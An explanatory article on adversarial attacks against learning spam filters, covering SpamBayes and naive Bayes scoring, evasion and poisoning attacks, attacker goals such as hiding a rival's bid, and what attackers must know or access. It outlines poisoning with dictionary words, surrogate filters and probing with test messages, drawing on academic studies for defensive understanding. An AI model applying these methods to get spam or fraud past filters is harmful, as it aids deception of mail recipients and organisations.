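# Adversarial attacks on spam filters: attacker goals and the knowledge each attack requires

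## How a spam filter scores a message and learns from mail

A spam filter is a program that separates unwanted bulk email (spam) from legitimate email (ham). Many filters learn to do this from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and attackers can exploit that learning. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a spam message so that the existing filter lets it through. In a poisoning attack, the attacker gets mail into the training examples so that the filter learns to misclassify mail. Attackers may want to deliver advertising or fraud, make the filter so unreliable that its owner turns it off, or block a particular message, such as a rival's bid. What they can achieve depends on what they know about the victim's mail and the filter, and on whether they can test messages or influence the training.

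Much of the published work uses filters simple enough to write down in a few lines. One is SpamBayes, an open-source filter. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), partly because it relies on machine learning alone and partly because it was popular, with over 700,000 downloads. BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use essentially the same method and differ from SpamBayes mainly in how they split up the text.

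### Tokens, labels and retraining

This kind of filter first splits each message into tokens, usually single words. SpamBayes takes tokens from both the body and the header, the lines that give the message's sender, subject and route. It then counts how many messages contain each token. When tokens are single words, word order doesn't affect the score, so shuffling a readable letter into a list of words would leave its score unchanged.

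The counts come from a training set, a collection of messages that someone has already labeled "spam" or "ham". SpamBayes' *Project documentation* defines ham as anything that isn't unsolicited bulk email, whether or not the recipient wanted it. For a personal filter, the labels come from one person's mailbox. The SpamBayes FAQ (2009) recommends training on a representative sample of one's own mail, preferably recent, because both people's interests and spam change.

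A large service can pool the labels of many users. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) used data from Hotmail's feedback loop, in which volunteers labelled some of the messages they received. The training set held 500,000 messages from before May 2004. Each volunteer had labelled too few messages to train a personal filter, so Lowd and Meek trained global filters on all the messages together. They kept only features that occurred at least ten times, which left just under 290,000. Most were tokens from the subject and body, but some were non-textual properties of the headers. They warn that such labels contain errors because users mislabel messages by accident or on purpose and disagree about what spam is.

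A spam filter needs retraining because the mail keeps changing. Nelson and colleagues assume an organisation that filters mail for many users, trains its filter on everything they receive, and retrains it periodically, for example every week. Mail that arrives one week, including anything an attacker sends, may therefore be used to train the filter the next week.

### The threshold and the two kinds of error

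The filter gives each message a spam score, which is higher the more the message resembles spam, and compares the score with a threshold to classify the message as spam or ham. A false positive is ham that the filter classifies as spam, and a false negative is spam that it classifies as ham. The false positive rate is the share of all ham that the filter misclassifies, and the false negative rate is the share of all spam that it misclassifies.

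Lowering the threshold blocks more spam but also more ham. A false negative rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, since a filter that blocks everything has no false negatives. For this reason, Lowd and Meek fixed the false positive rate at 10% for every filter and compared the false negative rates. They concede that 10% may seem excessive and attribute part of it to the labelling errors.

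For most users, a false positive does more harm than a false negative. Spam in the inbox takes a moment to delete, but ham in the spam folder may never be read because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, the typical user reads most of the inbox and rarely if ever looks in the spam folder. Service targets reflect this difference. Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes* gives targets of more than 99% for spam effectiveness and below 1 in 250,000 for the false positive ratio. However, one delivered phishing message (a fraud that imitates a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money) can easily do more damage than one lost newsletter. Microsoft always quarantines messages it classes as high-confidence phishing, and by default only administrators can view them there.

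### Naive Bayes: a weight for every word

According to Lowd and Meek, the first use of naive Bayes for spam dates from 1998, and many filters have adopted it since. The method asks how much more probable the message's contents are if the message is spam than if it is ham. Answering that exactly would require knowing how all the words in a message depend on each other. Naive Bayes assumes instead that, within spam and within ham, each word occurs independently of the others. The assumption is false (hence "naive"), but it turns the problem into addition. Counting only the tokens that are present, the score is

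log odds of spam = log [ P(spam) / P(ham) ] + Σ log [ P(token | spam) / P(token | ham) ]

where P(spam) is the share of incoming mail that is spam, P(token | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the token, and the sum runs over the tokens in the message. If the total exceeds the threshold, the filter classifies the message as spam.

Each term of the sum is the fixed weight of one token. The weight is positive if the token is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in ham. Suppose a word occurs in 2 of 2,500 spam messages and in 40 of 2,500 ham messages. It is twenty times as common in ham, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 1/20, or about −3.0. A word with the opposite counts has a weight of about +3.0, so adding both words to a message leaves its score unchanged.

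This cancelling matters a great deal for evasion because enough negative weight will offset any amount of positive weight, whether or not the hammy words have anything to do with the spammy ones. The other filter that Lowd and Meek tested, a maximum entropy model, also adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold, but its training sets the weights by a different criterion.

### How SpamBayes computes its score

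SpamBayes makes the same independence assumption but combines the evidence differently. Filtering on the spam probabilities of individual words goes back to Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002), which reported missing fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages with no false positives. Robinson's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* (2003) altered Graham's word probabilities, and SpamBayes follows Robinson's version. Nelson and colleagues describe it in three steps.

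The filter begins with a raw score for each token w:

P_S(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / [ N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w) ]

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N_S · N_H gives the share of spam that contains w, divided by the sum of that share and the share of ham that contains w. A word found only in spam scores 1, a word found only in ham scores 0, and a word equally common in both scores 0.5.

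Raw scores are unreliable for rare words. A word that has turned up once, in a spam message, gets a raw score of 1, the same as a word that has turned up in five hundred spam messages and no ham. The next step therefore pulls each score towards a starting belief:

f(w) = [ s / (s + N(w)) ] · x + [ N(w) / (s + N(w)) ] · P_S(w)

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w. The filter gives the score x to a word that appears in no training message, and s is the weight given to x, measured in messages. The more training messages contain w, the closer f(w) comes to the raw score.

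In the training set, the word from the previous illustration occurs in 2 of the 2,500 spam messages and 40 of the 2,500 ham messages, with x = 0.5 and s = 1. The arithmetic in this example is invented and does not come from Nelson and colleagues.

- Raw score: 2 / (2 + 40) ≈ 0.048, since the two halves of the training set are equal in size.
- Smoothed score: (1/43) · 0.5 + (42/43) · 0.048 ≈ 0.058, or about 0.06.

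With 42 sightings, the starting belief hardly matters, and the word's score of 0.06 is strong evidence of ham. Anyone who gets enough spam containing the word into the training set can raise that score. For the word seen once in spam, the raw score of 1 shrinks to 0.75. A word that the filter has never seen stays at 0.5.

The last step combines the token scores into a score for the whole message E. SpamBayes does not use every token. It discards those with scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and keeps at most 150 of the rest, those furthest from 0.5. With n tokens left, it computes

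I(E) = [ 1 + H(E) − S(E) ] / 2

H(E) = 1 − χ²₂ₙ( −2 Σ log f(w) )

Here χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and S(E) is the same expression as H(E) with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). The statistician Ronald Fisher devised this method to combine the results of independent significance tests. Although the letter H may suggest ham, H(E) is near 1 when the tokens have high spam scores, and S(E) is near 1 when they have low ones. The message score I(E) therefore runs from 0 for clear ham to 1 for clear spam.

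In another invented example, a message's only significant tokens are three words that each score 0.95. H is about 0.999 and S is about 0.006, so the message score is about 0.997. Adding three words that each score 0.058, like the one above, lowers H to about 0.14 and raises S to only about 0.11, so the message score drops to just over 0.5.

SpamBayes' developers wanted messages with conflicting evidence to score near 0.50, and the chi-square method reliably gives them that score. In *How low can you go?*, a message to the project's mailing list, Peters (2003) explained that the older Bayesian way of combining scores became absurdly confident when a message held a lot of evidence in both directions, whether its guess was right or wrong.

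By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if its score is 0.15 or lower, spam if its score is above 0.9, and unsure if its score is in between. Users can change both thresholds. Some email programs put unsure messages in a separate folder, and others leave them in the inbox.

The unsure band makes attacks on SpamBayes harder to evaluate. If an attacker lowers a spam message's score from 0.997 to 0.5, SpamBayes labels it unsure, but the recipient still sees it if their email program leaves unsure mail in the inbox. An attack can also harm the user by raising a ham message's score just above 0.15, which makes it unsure. Nelson and colleagues treat ham in the unsure band as nearly as bad as a false positive, and they note that a filter that labeled everything unsure would save its user no time. For damaged filters, they therefore count ham labeled "spam" separately from ham labeled "spam or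 unsure", and the second figure can be much larger.

### What surrounds the text classifier in a large mail service

A personal copy of SpamBayes decides alone whether a message is spam, but in a large mail service the filter that reads the text is one of several checks, and the earlier ones stop much of the spam before it gets there. Incoming mail in Microsoft 365 first passes through connection filtering, which checks the sending server's reputation. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* on spam protection, this check uses the server's IP address and detects most spam. Malware scanning and the organisation's own mail rules come next. Content filtering then classifies the message, for instance as spam, bulk mail or phishing. It also relies on thresholds, with Microsoft assigning a spam confidence level where 5 or 6 means spam and 7 to 9 means high-confidence spam. The service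 can still remove a message from the mailbox after delivery.

Sender authentication tests whether a message really comes from the domain it names. Three standards do most of this work:

- SPF lets a domain publish the list of servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check.
- DMARC tells the receiver what to do with mail that fails, and requires the authenticated domain to match the one in the "From" line.

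Google's *Email sender guidelines* require all three from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail has been stepping up enforcement since November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections of non-compliant mail. Authentication identifies the sender but doesn't show that anyone wants the message, since a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it properly. Microsoft also supplements the standards with its own judgement, and a message can pass its composite authentication because of what Microsoft calls "safe sender history".

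Reputation and user reports fill some of the gaps left by authentication. When recipients mark a domain's mail as spam, its reputation falls and its later messages are more likely to go to the spam folder. Google tells bulk senders to keep the rate of such reports below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. Delivery gets worse as the rate rises, with no single cut-off. Reports also help train the classifiers. Microsoft's content filter learns from known spam and phishing and from Outlook.com users' feedback. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) likewise describes filters that learn from users' actions. An attacker who wants to influence training would most likely do so through these reports.

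Text classifiers have also changed. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (2024) credits a new large language model, trained on phishing, malware and spam, with blocking 20% more spam than before and reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. These are Google's own figures, and it published no method for them. Filters built on language models keep much of the older method. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, adapted two such models, BERT and GPT-2, by training them on labelled spam and ham, and judged them by the same two error rates. However, these models do not give each word a fixed weight, because they process each token in the context of the others.

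Outsiders cannot tell how much of the final decision depends on the text, because Microsoft describes its content filtering as proprietary and Google names its signals without giving their weights. A failure in January 2026 did show that Gmail's filtering involves several services. A fault in one component of Gmail's mail processing caused a flood of retries that overloaded the spam-checking systems for almost five hours, and Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) describes engineers adding capacity to several services, including a separate one for detecting abuse.

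An attack that works only by choosing words directly affects the content filter and its training data. It doesn't help a sender whose server the connection filter has already blocked. In a service like Gmail or Microsoft 365, the success rates that researchers measure on a text classifier alone therefore apply to mail that has passed the sender checks. These rates are closest to the full risk where an organisation runs a filter like SpamBayes with few checks before it, or where the attacker sends from an account that already has a good reputation.

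## What the attacker wants

Attackers want a spam filter to produce either false negatives or false positives. What an error is worth to them, and how often they need it, depends on their purpose. Nelson and colleagues name two purposes, exposing the victim to an advertisement and keeping a legitimate message from the victim. It helps to divide these further, because fraud pays differently from advertising, and wrecking a filter is a different project from slipping past it. That gives four goals, each with its own measure of success:

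- **Advertising for profit.** The sender succeeds by making enough sales to cover the cost of sending.
- **Fraud or phishing aimed at a few chosen people.** One recipient who pays a false invoice or gives up a password may be enough.
- **Making the filter useless.** The attacker succeeds when the victim switches the filter off or stops relying on it.
- **Blocking a particular legitimate message.** The recipient must fail to read it in time to act on it.

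### Advertising, and why tiny response rates can pay

Bulk advertising makes money as long as

conversion rate × profit per sale > cost of sending one message

where the conversion rate is the share of messages sent that end in a sale. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, compare this with advertising by post. By the estimates they cite, a thousand letters cost between $250 and $1,000, and on average 2.15% of recipients respond. At the cheap end, a million letters cost $250,000 and bring in 21,500 responses, at roughly $12 each. Sending an email costs so little that the conversion rate can fall almost to zero before the sender loses money.

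Before 2008, estimates of spam's conversion rate, the share of messages that lead to a sale, were mostly guesswork. The best-known figure came from a Wall Street Journal investigation of a single spammer, who reportedly got a conversion rate of 0.00036 on ten million messages for a herbal stimulant. Researchers wanted to measure the rate without sending spam themselves, so they infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that was already sending it. Storm's operators passed orders to the sending machines through intermediate machines. The researchers ran eight of these intermediates and changed the links in some of the spam, so that people who clicked landed on copies of the advertised sites that took no card details and installed nothing dangerous.

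They followed three campaigns in the spring of 2008. One advertised an online pharmacy. The other two were disguised as an electronic postcard and an April Fool joke, and aimed to get recipients to install the program that would add their computers to the botnet.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
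| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases or installations | 28 | 316 | 225 |

The pharmacy campaign produced one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The 28 sales, at an average price of nearly $100, would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. Kanich and colleagues estimate that they saw about 1.5% of Storm's machines, which would put the whole campaign's revenue near $7,000 a day. If Storm had sent pharmacy spam continuously, it might have grossed $3.5 million a year. Kanich and colleagues call the assumption behind that extrapolation dangerous and strongly warn other researchers against using their conversion rates in other contexts.

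At a little under $80 per million messages, hiring someone to send this campaign would have cost more than $25,000, roughly ten times what it grossed. A pharmacy that pays others to advertise for it typically keeps only about half of each sale, so the price would have had to be twenty times lower for a paying customer to make a profit. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators were selling the drugs themselves, partly because the pharmacy campaign went to much the same mix of email domains as the campaigns that spread the botnet. In that case their main expense was labour, which the researchers estimated at the cost of two or three good programmers.

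These figures also give a rough ceiling on what a bulk sender can spend on each recipient. The campaign grossed just under $8 per million messages. With half of that going to the pharmacy, about $4 per million remains, or 0.0004 cents per message. That is too little to pay a person to do anything for one recipient, such as finding out which words appear in that recipient's normal mail, but the budget still allows work that a programmer does once and a machine repeats millions of times. Storm's machines built each message from a template with gaps filled from word lists, so that no two messages were quite the same. Kanich and colleagues say that content filters forced spammers to develop such template engines.

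Bulk senders have good reason to care about filters. The researchers added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists and checked where the pharmacy spam landed. About 1 message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, about 1 in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filtering appliance, set slightly more permissively than its default, let through about 1 in 760. If sales rise in proportion to the messages people see, senders who doubled the share of messages reaching Gmail inboxes would double their sales there without sending more. These results come from one campaign over a short period, so they can't be used to rank the services. The researchers also found many small domains that seemed to have no effective filtering, so an advertiser could make sales without getting past a good filter.

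Some spam makes money without selling a product. In stock spam, the sender buys shares in a thinly traded company, emails enthusiastic tips about it, and profits if the price rises. These messages don't need a link to a shop, so a filter can't stop the scheme by blocking such links.

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised grossed around $200 million a year worldwide. They estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times that revenue, and note that the cost would be much higher if firms hadn't invested in anti-spam technology. The revenue estimate draws on the work of researchers who infiltrated spammers' operations, so it shares some of the uncertainty of studies like the one of Storm.

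Both revenue estimates are old, but the volume of spam is still large. The security company Kaspersky (2026) reports from its own telemetry that 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025 was spam. It counts scams, phishing and malware as spam, as well as advertising. VerKo (2026), in *«Почта Mail» заблокировала 5 млрд спам-писем за три месяца*, reports that one Russian email service blocked five billion spam messages in the third quarter of 2026, including fraud that posed as offers of educational services. These figures measure message volume and give little idea of what bulk advertising earns today.

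### Fraud aimed at a few chosen people

The response to spam depends heavily on what the sender asks the recipient to do. In the Storm campaigns, the share of messages that led someone to run the fake postcard program was about 47 times the pharmacy's conversion rate, and the share for the April Fool version was about 69 times that rate. Running a program costs the recipient nothing at the time, whereas buying pills costs $100. The sender gains machines for the botnet instead of money, and Kanich and colleagues estimate that such campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 of them every day.

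An attacker who picks the victims can raise both the chance of success and the payoff. The most worth spending on a message is its chance of success multiplied by its payoff. As an invented example, suppose a false invoice would bring in $50,000 and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Each attempt is then worth $50, more than ten million times the Storm budget. This attacker can therefore afford knowledge that the pharmacy spammer can't. Fifty dollars pays for some reading about the company, a guess at who approves its payments, and a message written for that one person. Across a handful of targets, the budget might also pay for a properly authenticated domain.

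Recent descriptions of real fraud are consistent with this. SunStar's *Kaspersky reports 15% growth in malicious email attacks in 2025* describes business email compromise, in which the fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier. In 2025 these attackers added fake forwarded emails to their messages to make them more persuasive. Kaspersky's anti-spam expert Roman Dedenok says targeted campaigns now match their content to real corporate events and processes, and generative AI lets attackers personalise phishing at scale with little effort. If he is right about the effort, the difference between bulk and targeted attackers is shrinking, since even attackers with small budgets could tailor their messages to some extent. However, Kaspersky sells protection against such attacks, and Dedenok gives no measurement of the effort required.

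The wording of this mail also gives a text filter less evidence. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, describe the phishing they saw while testing eleven email security products for Virus Bulletin, a testing organisation. The messages used ordinary pretexts, such as an account problem, an invoice, a bank notice or a subscription renewal, and many came from authenticated or plausible senders. The danger appeared only after the recipient followed a link through redirects and browser checks, and an automated scanner might receive a harmless page. A convincing false invoice can share nearly all its words with a real one, so the fraudster has little need to add ham-like words.

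Sender checks can fail for a similar reason. SunStar reports that fraudsters sent spam from OpenAI's real addresses by misusing its feature for inviting colleagues to a team. Authentication would correctly confirm that OpenAI's servers had sent these messages.

Targeted fraud therefore clearly exists, although much of the evidence comes from companies that sell or test filters. This evidence covers the mail that attackers send and doesn't give a conversion rate comparable to Storm's, so the $50 figure above remains an illustration.

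### Making the filter useless

An attacker can also get more spam seen by making the filter block legitimate mail, or ham. Nelson and colleagues argue that if the filter sends enough ham to the spam folder, the victim will switch it off, or at least search the spam folder often for lost mail. Either way, the victim sees more spam. This is the reasoning behind their dictionary attack, which trains the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

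The success of this attack depends on whether users decide to keep the filter. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) notes that users who detect a failing system may lose confidence in it and abandon it, and that the risks can be even greater if they don't notice the failure. The experiments on SpamBayes measured how much legitimate mail the filter lost. The researchers inferred from this that most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter, but they didn't observe users making that choice. Someone who gets ten messages a day may tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a busy sales office.

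The victim must also be able to turn the filter off. Someone with a personal copy of SpamBayes can do so, as can an organisation that runs its own filter. It is less clear for a large service such as Microsoft's, where users can't turn off the quarantine for high-confidence phishing.

Switching off an organisation's spam filter might not be worth the effort for a bulk advertiser. Storm's pharmacy campaign grossed about $33 per million messages that mail servers accepted, and an organisation with a thousand mailboxes would have to receive a thousand messages in each to reach a million. Switching off the filter might multiply the revenue many times and still leave a small sum, and every other spammer who mails the organisation would benefit without doing any of the work. The attack makes more sense for a fraudster who needs one valuable message to arrive, or for someone who just wants to disrupt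 the victim's mail.

There is much less evidence for this goal than for advertising. Nelson and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a research collection of old mail, and Barreno and colleagues present their version as a hypothetical scenario. The Storm study found that Storm's machines kept dropping off a widely used blocklist of spam-sending addresses and returning to it, typically five times each. The researchers considered whether the operators were tampering with this defence by getting their machines removed, but much of the turnover came from a few mass removals, which they took to be glitches in the list's maintenance.

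### Keeping one message from being read

An attacker may want the filter to block a particular legitimate email. In the usual example, a bidder for a contract sends the customer spam filled with words that a rival's bid is likely to contain. The customer's filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and sends the rival's bid to the spam folder. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack.

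An attacker who wants to hide a bid from a customer needs the filter to keep working, unlike one who wants it switched off. If the customer starts to lose other mail, they may look in the spam folder and find the bid. Even if the filter marks the bid as spam, the attack fails if the customer reads that folder anyway. The bid only has to stay hidden until the deadline. A score in SpamBayes' unsure band may be enough if it keeps the bid out of the inbox.

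A bidder who stands to make a million dollars from a contract could reasonably spend thousands on even a one per cent better chance of winning it. Like the invoice fraudster, this attacker can afford to research one victim in detail.

The bidding case is hypothetical, however, and Nelson and colleagues cite no bidder who has tried it. Barreno and colleagues give a similar example of a merchant who wants a security system to block customers from reaching a competitor's web store. The experiments show only that an attacker can make a spam filter filter out a chosen message.

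A real case would also be hard to prove. The customer doesn't notice that a bid they never expected is missing, and the rival hears nothing and may assume that the bid was too high. Even if someone finds the bid in the spam folder, it looks like an ordinary false positive. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an organisation awarding large contracts by email is safe. The organisation would do better to judge the risk by the harm a lost message would cause, and to confirm receipt of bids by some other route.

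A rival could pursue the same end without touching the filter's vocabulary:

- False spam complaints to a mail provider could damage the sender's reputation.
- A false listing on a blocklist could stop the sender's mail at the server. At most of the domains that Kanich and colleagues examined, a machine delivered a smaller share of its spam after it appeared on the blocklist, though other effects of sustained spamming may have contributed.
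- A flood of unwanted mail, for instance from hundreds of newsletters to which someone has signed up the victim's address, could bury the message in the inbox.

Complaints and blocklisting would affect the rival's mail to many recipients at once, so the rival would be more likely to notice. A flood of mail hits one recipient, who notices it immediately but may still overlook the important message. Protecting the training set does not defend against any of these attacks.

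### Three axes for placing the goals

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on learning systems along three axes, using spam filters as their running example. The axes apply to any system that learns to separate hostile from harmless input.

- **Influence.** A *Causative* attack alters the filter's training. An *Exploratory* attack leaves the training alone and exploits errors that the filter already makes.
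- **Security violation.** An *Integrity* attack gets hostile input accepted, which for a spam filter means false negatives. An *Availability* attack denies the user normal service, usually through false positives.
- **Specificity.** A *Targeted* attack concerns one particular message. An *Indiscriminate* attack concerns a broad class of messages.

Evasion attacks are therefore Exploratory Integrity attacks, and poisoning attacks are Causative. The axes are independent, which gives at least eight classes, though Barreno and colleagues add that each axis, especially the last, is a spectrum. The four goals fall mainly into the following classes.

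| Goal | Influence | Violation | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising for profit | Usually Exploratory | Integrity | Indiscriminate if any of many versions will do |
| Fraud on chosen people | Usually Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted if one particular message must arrive |
| Making the filter useless | Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate |
| Blocking a particular message | Causative by poisoning, Exploratory by flooding | Availability | Targeted |

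For spam that has to get through, "Targeted" refers to the message, not to the number of people who receive it. A spammer who must deliver one exact text to ten million people is making a Targeted attack, while one who will settle for any of a hundred variants is making an Indiscriminate one. The second spammer has the easier task, because only one variant has to get past the filter.

The first two rows include the word "usually" because some senders poison the filter's training data before their campaign. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who first sends harmless messages containing the same words as a planned advertisement, in a different order. A filter that ignores word order learns those words as ham and later accepts the advertisement. The attack requires the filter to retrain on the harmless messages before the campaign starts, and it is harder with words that the filter already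 treats as strong signs of spam. Nelson and colleagues exclude this attack from their experiments by assuming that the victim always trains on the attacker's mail as spam.

To simplify their analysis, Barreno and colleagues also assume that an attack benefits the attacker about as much as it harms the defender, though they say their arguments don't depend on this. If Rao and Reiley's estimates are even roughly right, advertising spam does far more harm to defenders than it benefits spammers, so a defender who values a filter by what spammers earn will spend much too little on it.

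The violation axis classifies an attack by the immediate error it causes, which may not reveal the attacker's motive. An attacker who poisons a filter so that its owner turns it off makes an Availability attack, even if the goal is to deliver advertising. Barreno and colleagues also class flooding as an Availability attack, because it lets in unwanted mail so that the victim misses wanted mail. Nelson and colleagues found that their poisoning only marginally affected how the filter classified spam, so a test that counted only false negatives would not have detected the damage before the owner turned the filter off.

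## What the attacker knows and what it can do

An attacker may know a lot about the target's mail but have little access to the filter, or the reverse. For example, a rival bidder may be able to guess most words of the bid they want blocked, yet have no way to see how the customer's filter treats a message. A spammer with a free account at a large mail service can send it test messages all day to see how the filter treats them, but knows nothing about any particular recipient.

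Knowledge is what an attacker has found out about the victim's mail and the filter. Access is the ability to see the filter's decisions on test messages, get mail into its training set, or influence the label that mail receives. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021), a survey of attacks on security products that use machine learning, also lists access to the training set separately from knowledge of the model. The distinction matters in practice because keeping mail confidential limits an attacker's knowledge but not its access, and selecting training mail carefully does the reverse.

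### Knowledge of the victim's mail

Nelson and colleagues express the attacker's knowledge as the probability that each word will appear in the victim's next legitimate message, and they use these probabilities to derive the best poisoning message. The attacker may know as little as the victim's language or as much as the exact text of a coming message.

An attacker can easily learn which language the target uses, usually from the company's website. The attacker can then take words from a dictionary, but it lacks the slang and misspellings found in real mail.

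General word frequencies show which words people use, and anyone can get them. Lowd and Meek took theirs from 1987 Reuters news articles, the British National Corpus (a collection of written and spoken English), and a list of the most common words on Usenet discussion groups in 1992. They used these substitutes because they assumed that the average attacker can't easily get ham. For spam, they could use a month of messages from a public archive. An attacker looking for words that are common in ham and rare in spam therefore has good evidence about the spam but has to guess at the ham from sources such as 1987 news, which is a poor guide to what people write in office email.

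Collecting the jargon of the victim's trade takes a little more work. Companies publish much of it in brochures, job advertisements and product pages, so an outsider could probably collect a useful amount in an afternoon. A bulk advertiser can't spend that long on each victim, and would have to automate the work or use the same vocabulary for a whole trade.

Samples of the victim's own mail are much harder to get. An attacker can write to the sales address and keep the reply, but a filter trains on the mail the victim receives, and a reply mainly shows what the victim writes. A supplier's hacked mailbox would be far more useful, since it would hold mail sent to the victim. Large collections of a company's mail seldom become public. Enron's did, and Nelson and colleagues used mail from a collection based on it in their experiments.

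An attacker may come quite close to knowing the text of an expected message, although this sounds like the least plausible case. Nelson and colleagues point out that competing bids may follow a common template, and that an attacker can include the names of the competing companies, their products and their employees in the attack emails. Published tender documents may also supply headings and technical terms. The attacker still won't know the price or the details of the offer, and Nelson and colleagues consider it more realistic that the attacker guesses only a fraction of the words. Automated notices are probably easier to predict than bids, because every customer of the same bank or shop receives nearly the same text.

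### Knowledge of the filter

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three things an attacker may know about a learning system: its algorithm, its features and its data. In a spam filter, the features are mostly tokens.

Huang and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows the algorithm. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. The assumption is true for SpamBayes, since anyone can download its source code. An outsider knows much less about the filters in Gmail or Microsoft 365. The features a filter uses are a little easier to keep secret, but Huang and colleagues warn that many are standard. An attacker who guesses that a text filter looks at single words will often be right.

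Training data is harder to obtain, partly because organisations protect their users' mail for reasons unrelated to the filter. If the filter has trained on the attacker's own spam, the attacker knows that part of the data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which concerns another common type of classifier, describes full knowledge of the training data as generally unrealistic.

To learn the filter's weights directly, an outsider would need a copy of the trained filter. The copy could come from an insider or a break-in, or the attacker could buy one if the vendor ships the same trained filter to every customer. The attacker may also be able to work out the weights without a copy. Lowd and Meek note that anyone with the exact training data and configuration of their naive Bayes filter could discover its exact weights.

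### Access to decisions, training and labels

To test messages against a filter, an attacker needs a user's access to it, as Lowd and Meek point out. At a public mail service, the attacker can open an account, much like the test accounts in the Storm study. Testing a company's filter requires a mailbox inside the company or an accomplice who has one. If the filter runs on one person's computer, an outsider has almost no way to learn what it blocks. A reply from the victim shows that a message got through, but the lack of a reply says very little about whether the filter blocked it.

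The number of test messages worth sending also depends on how much spam the attack will get through. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for a word list that gets 10 million messages past a filter. If the filter guards only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests might be too many. Rosenberg and colleagues add that many queries from the same computer may arouse suspicion and lead a service to stop answering.

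Anyone can send mail to a victim, but it may not end up in the training set. Nelson and colleagues assume that some of it will, which they call the contamination assumption, and they consider three ways of retraining:

- If the victim trains on all incoming mail, the attacker's mail goes in with the rest.
- If the victim labels a training set by hand, the attacker's mail goes in as spam, because it is spam.
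- If the victim trains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker must write messages that the current filter gets wrong. Nelson and colleagues think this may be possible.

They leave out the possibility that someone inspects the training mail and removes suspicious messages. The assumption is quite plausible for an organisation that trains on all the mail it receives, but harder to meet at a large service. To make up 1% of a training set as large as Lowd and Meek's 500,000 Hotmail messages, an attacker would need about 5,000 labelled messages, and in that system volunteers supplied the labels.

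An attacker can write almost anything in the messages they send but can't change anyone else's mail. Huang and colleagues point out that a sender can't fully control a message's route or arrival time and has no control over the information that mail relays add. Nelson and colleagues therefore let their attacker write any body text but not choose the headers.

An attacker can easily get its messages labelled as spam. Huang and colleagues think it is difficult to trick users into labelling spam as ham, and more realistic to trick them into labelling ham as spam, for instance by scrambling a legitimate message and adding spam-like elements. This assumes that users are honest, but in a webmail service the attacker can open accounts and mislabel mail on purpose. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the situation dramatically and leave it to future work. Google and Microsoft both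 learn from users' actions, so the owner of a large service can't assume that attackers are unable to get their messages labelled as ham.

### Perfect knowledge, limited knowledge and surrogate filters

Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, a review of research on attacks against learning systems, write the attacker's knowledge as

θ = (D, X, f, w)

where D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm and w the trained parameters, such as word weights. A hat over a letter means that the attacker has only a substitute or an estimate. Their settings differ in how many letters carry a hat:

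- **Perfect knowledge, (D, X, f, w).** The attacker knows everything about the filter. This is the white-box setting, and it gives an upper bound on the damage.
- **Limited knowledge with surrogate data, (D̂, X, f, ŵ).** The attacker knows, for example, that the filter is naive Bayes on single words, but has to collect similar mail and estimate the weights from it.
- **Limited knowledge with a surrogate learner, (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ).** The attacker knows the features but must also guess the algorithm.
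- **"Zero knowledge", (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ).** The attacker has no exact knowledge of any item but can query the filter. This is the black-box setting.

In the limited-knowledge settings, the attacker builds a surrogate, which is their own stand-in for the victim's filter. They train it on spam and on legitimate mail (ham) as close to the victim's as they can get. If they can get decisions from the real filter, they can use these as labels. They can then read every weight in the surrogate, work out which changes get a message past it, and send the changed message to the victim.

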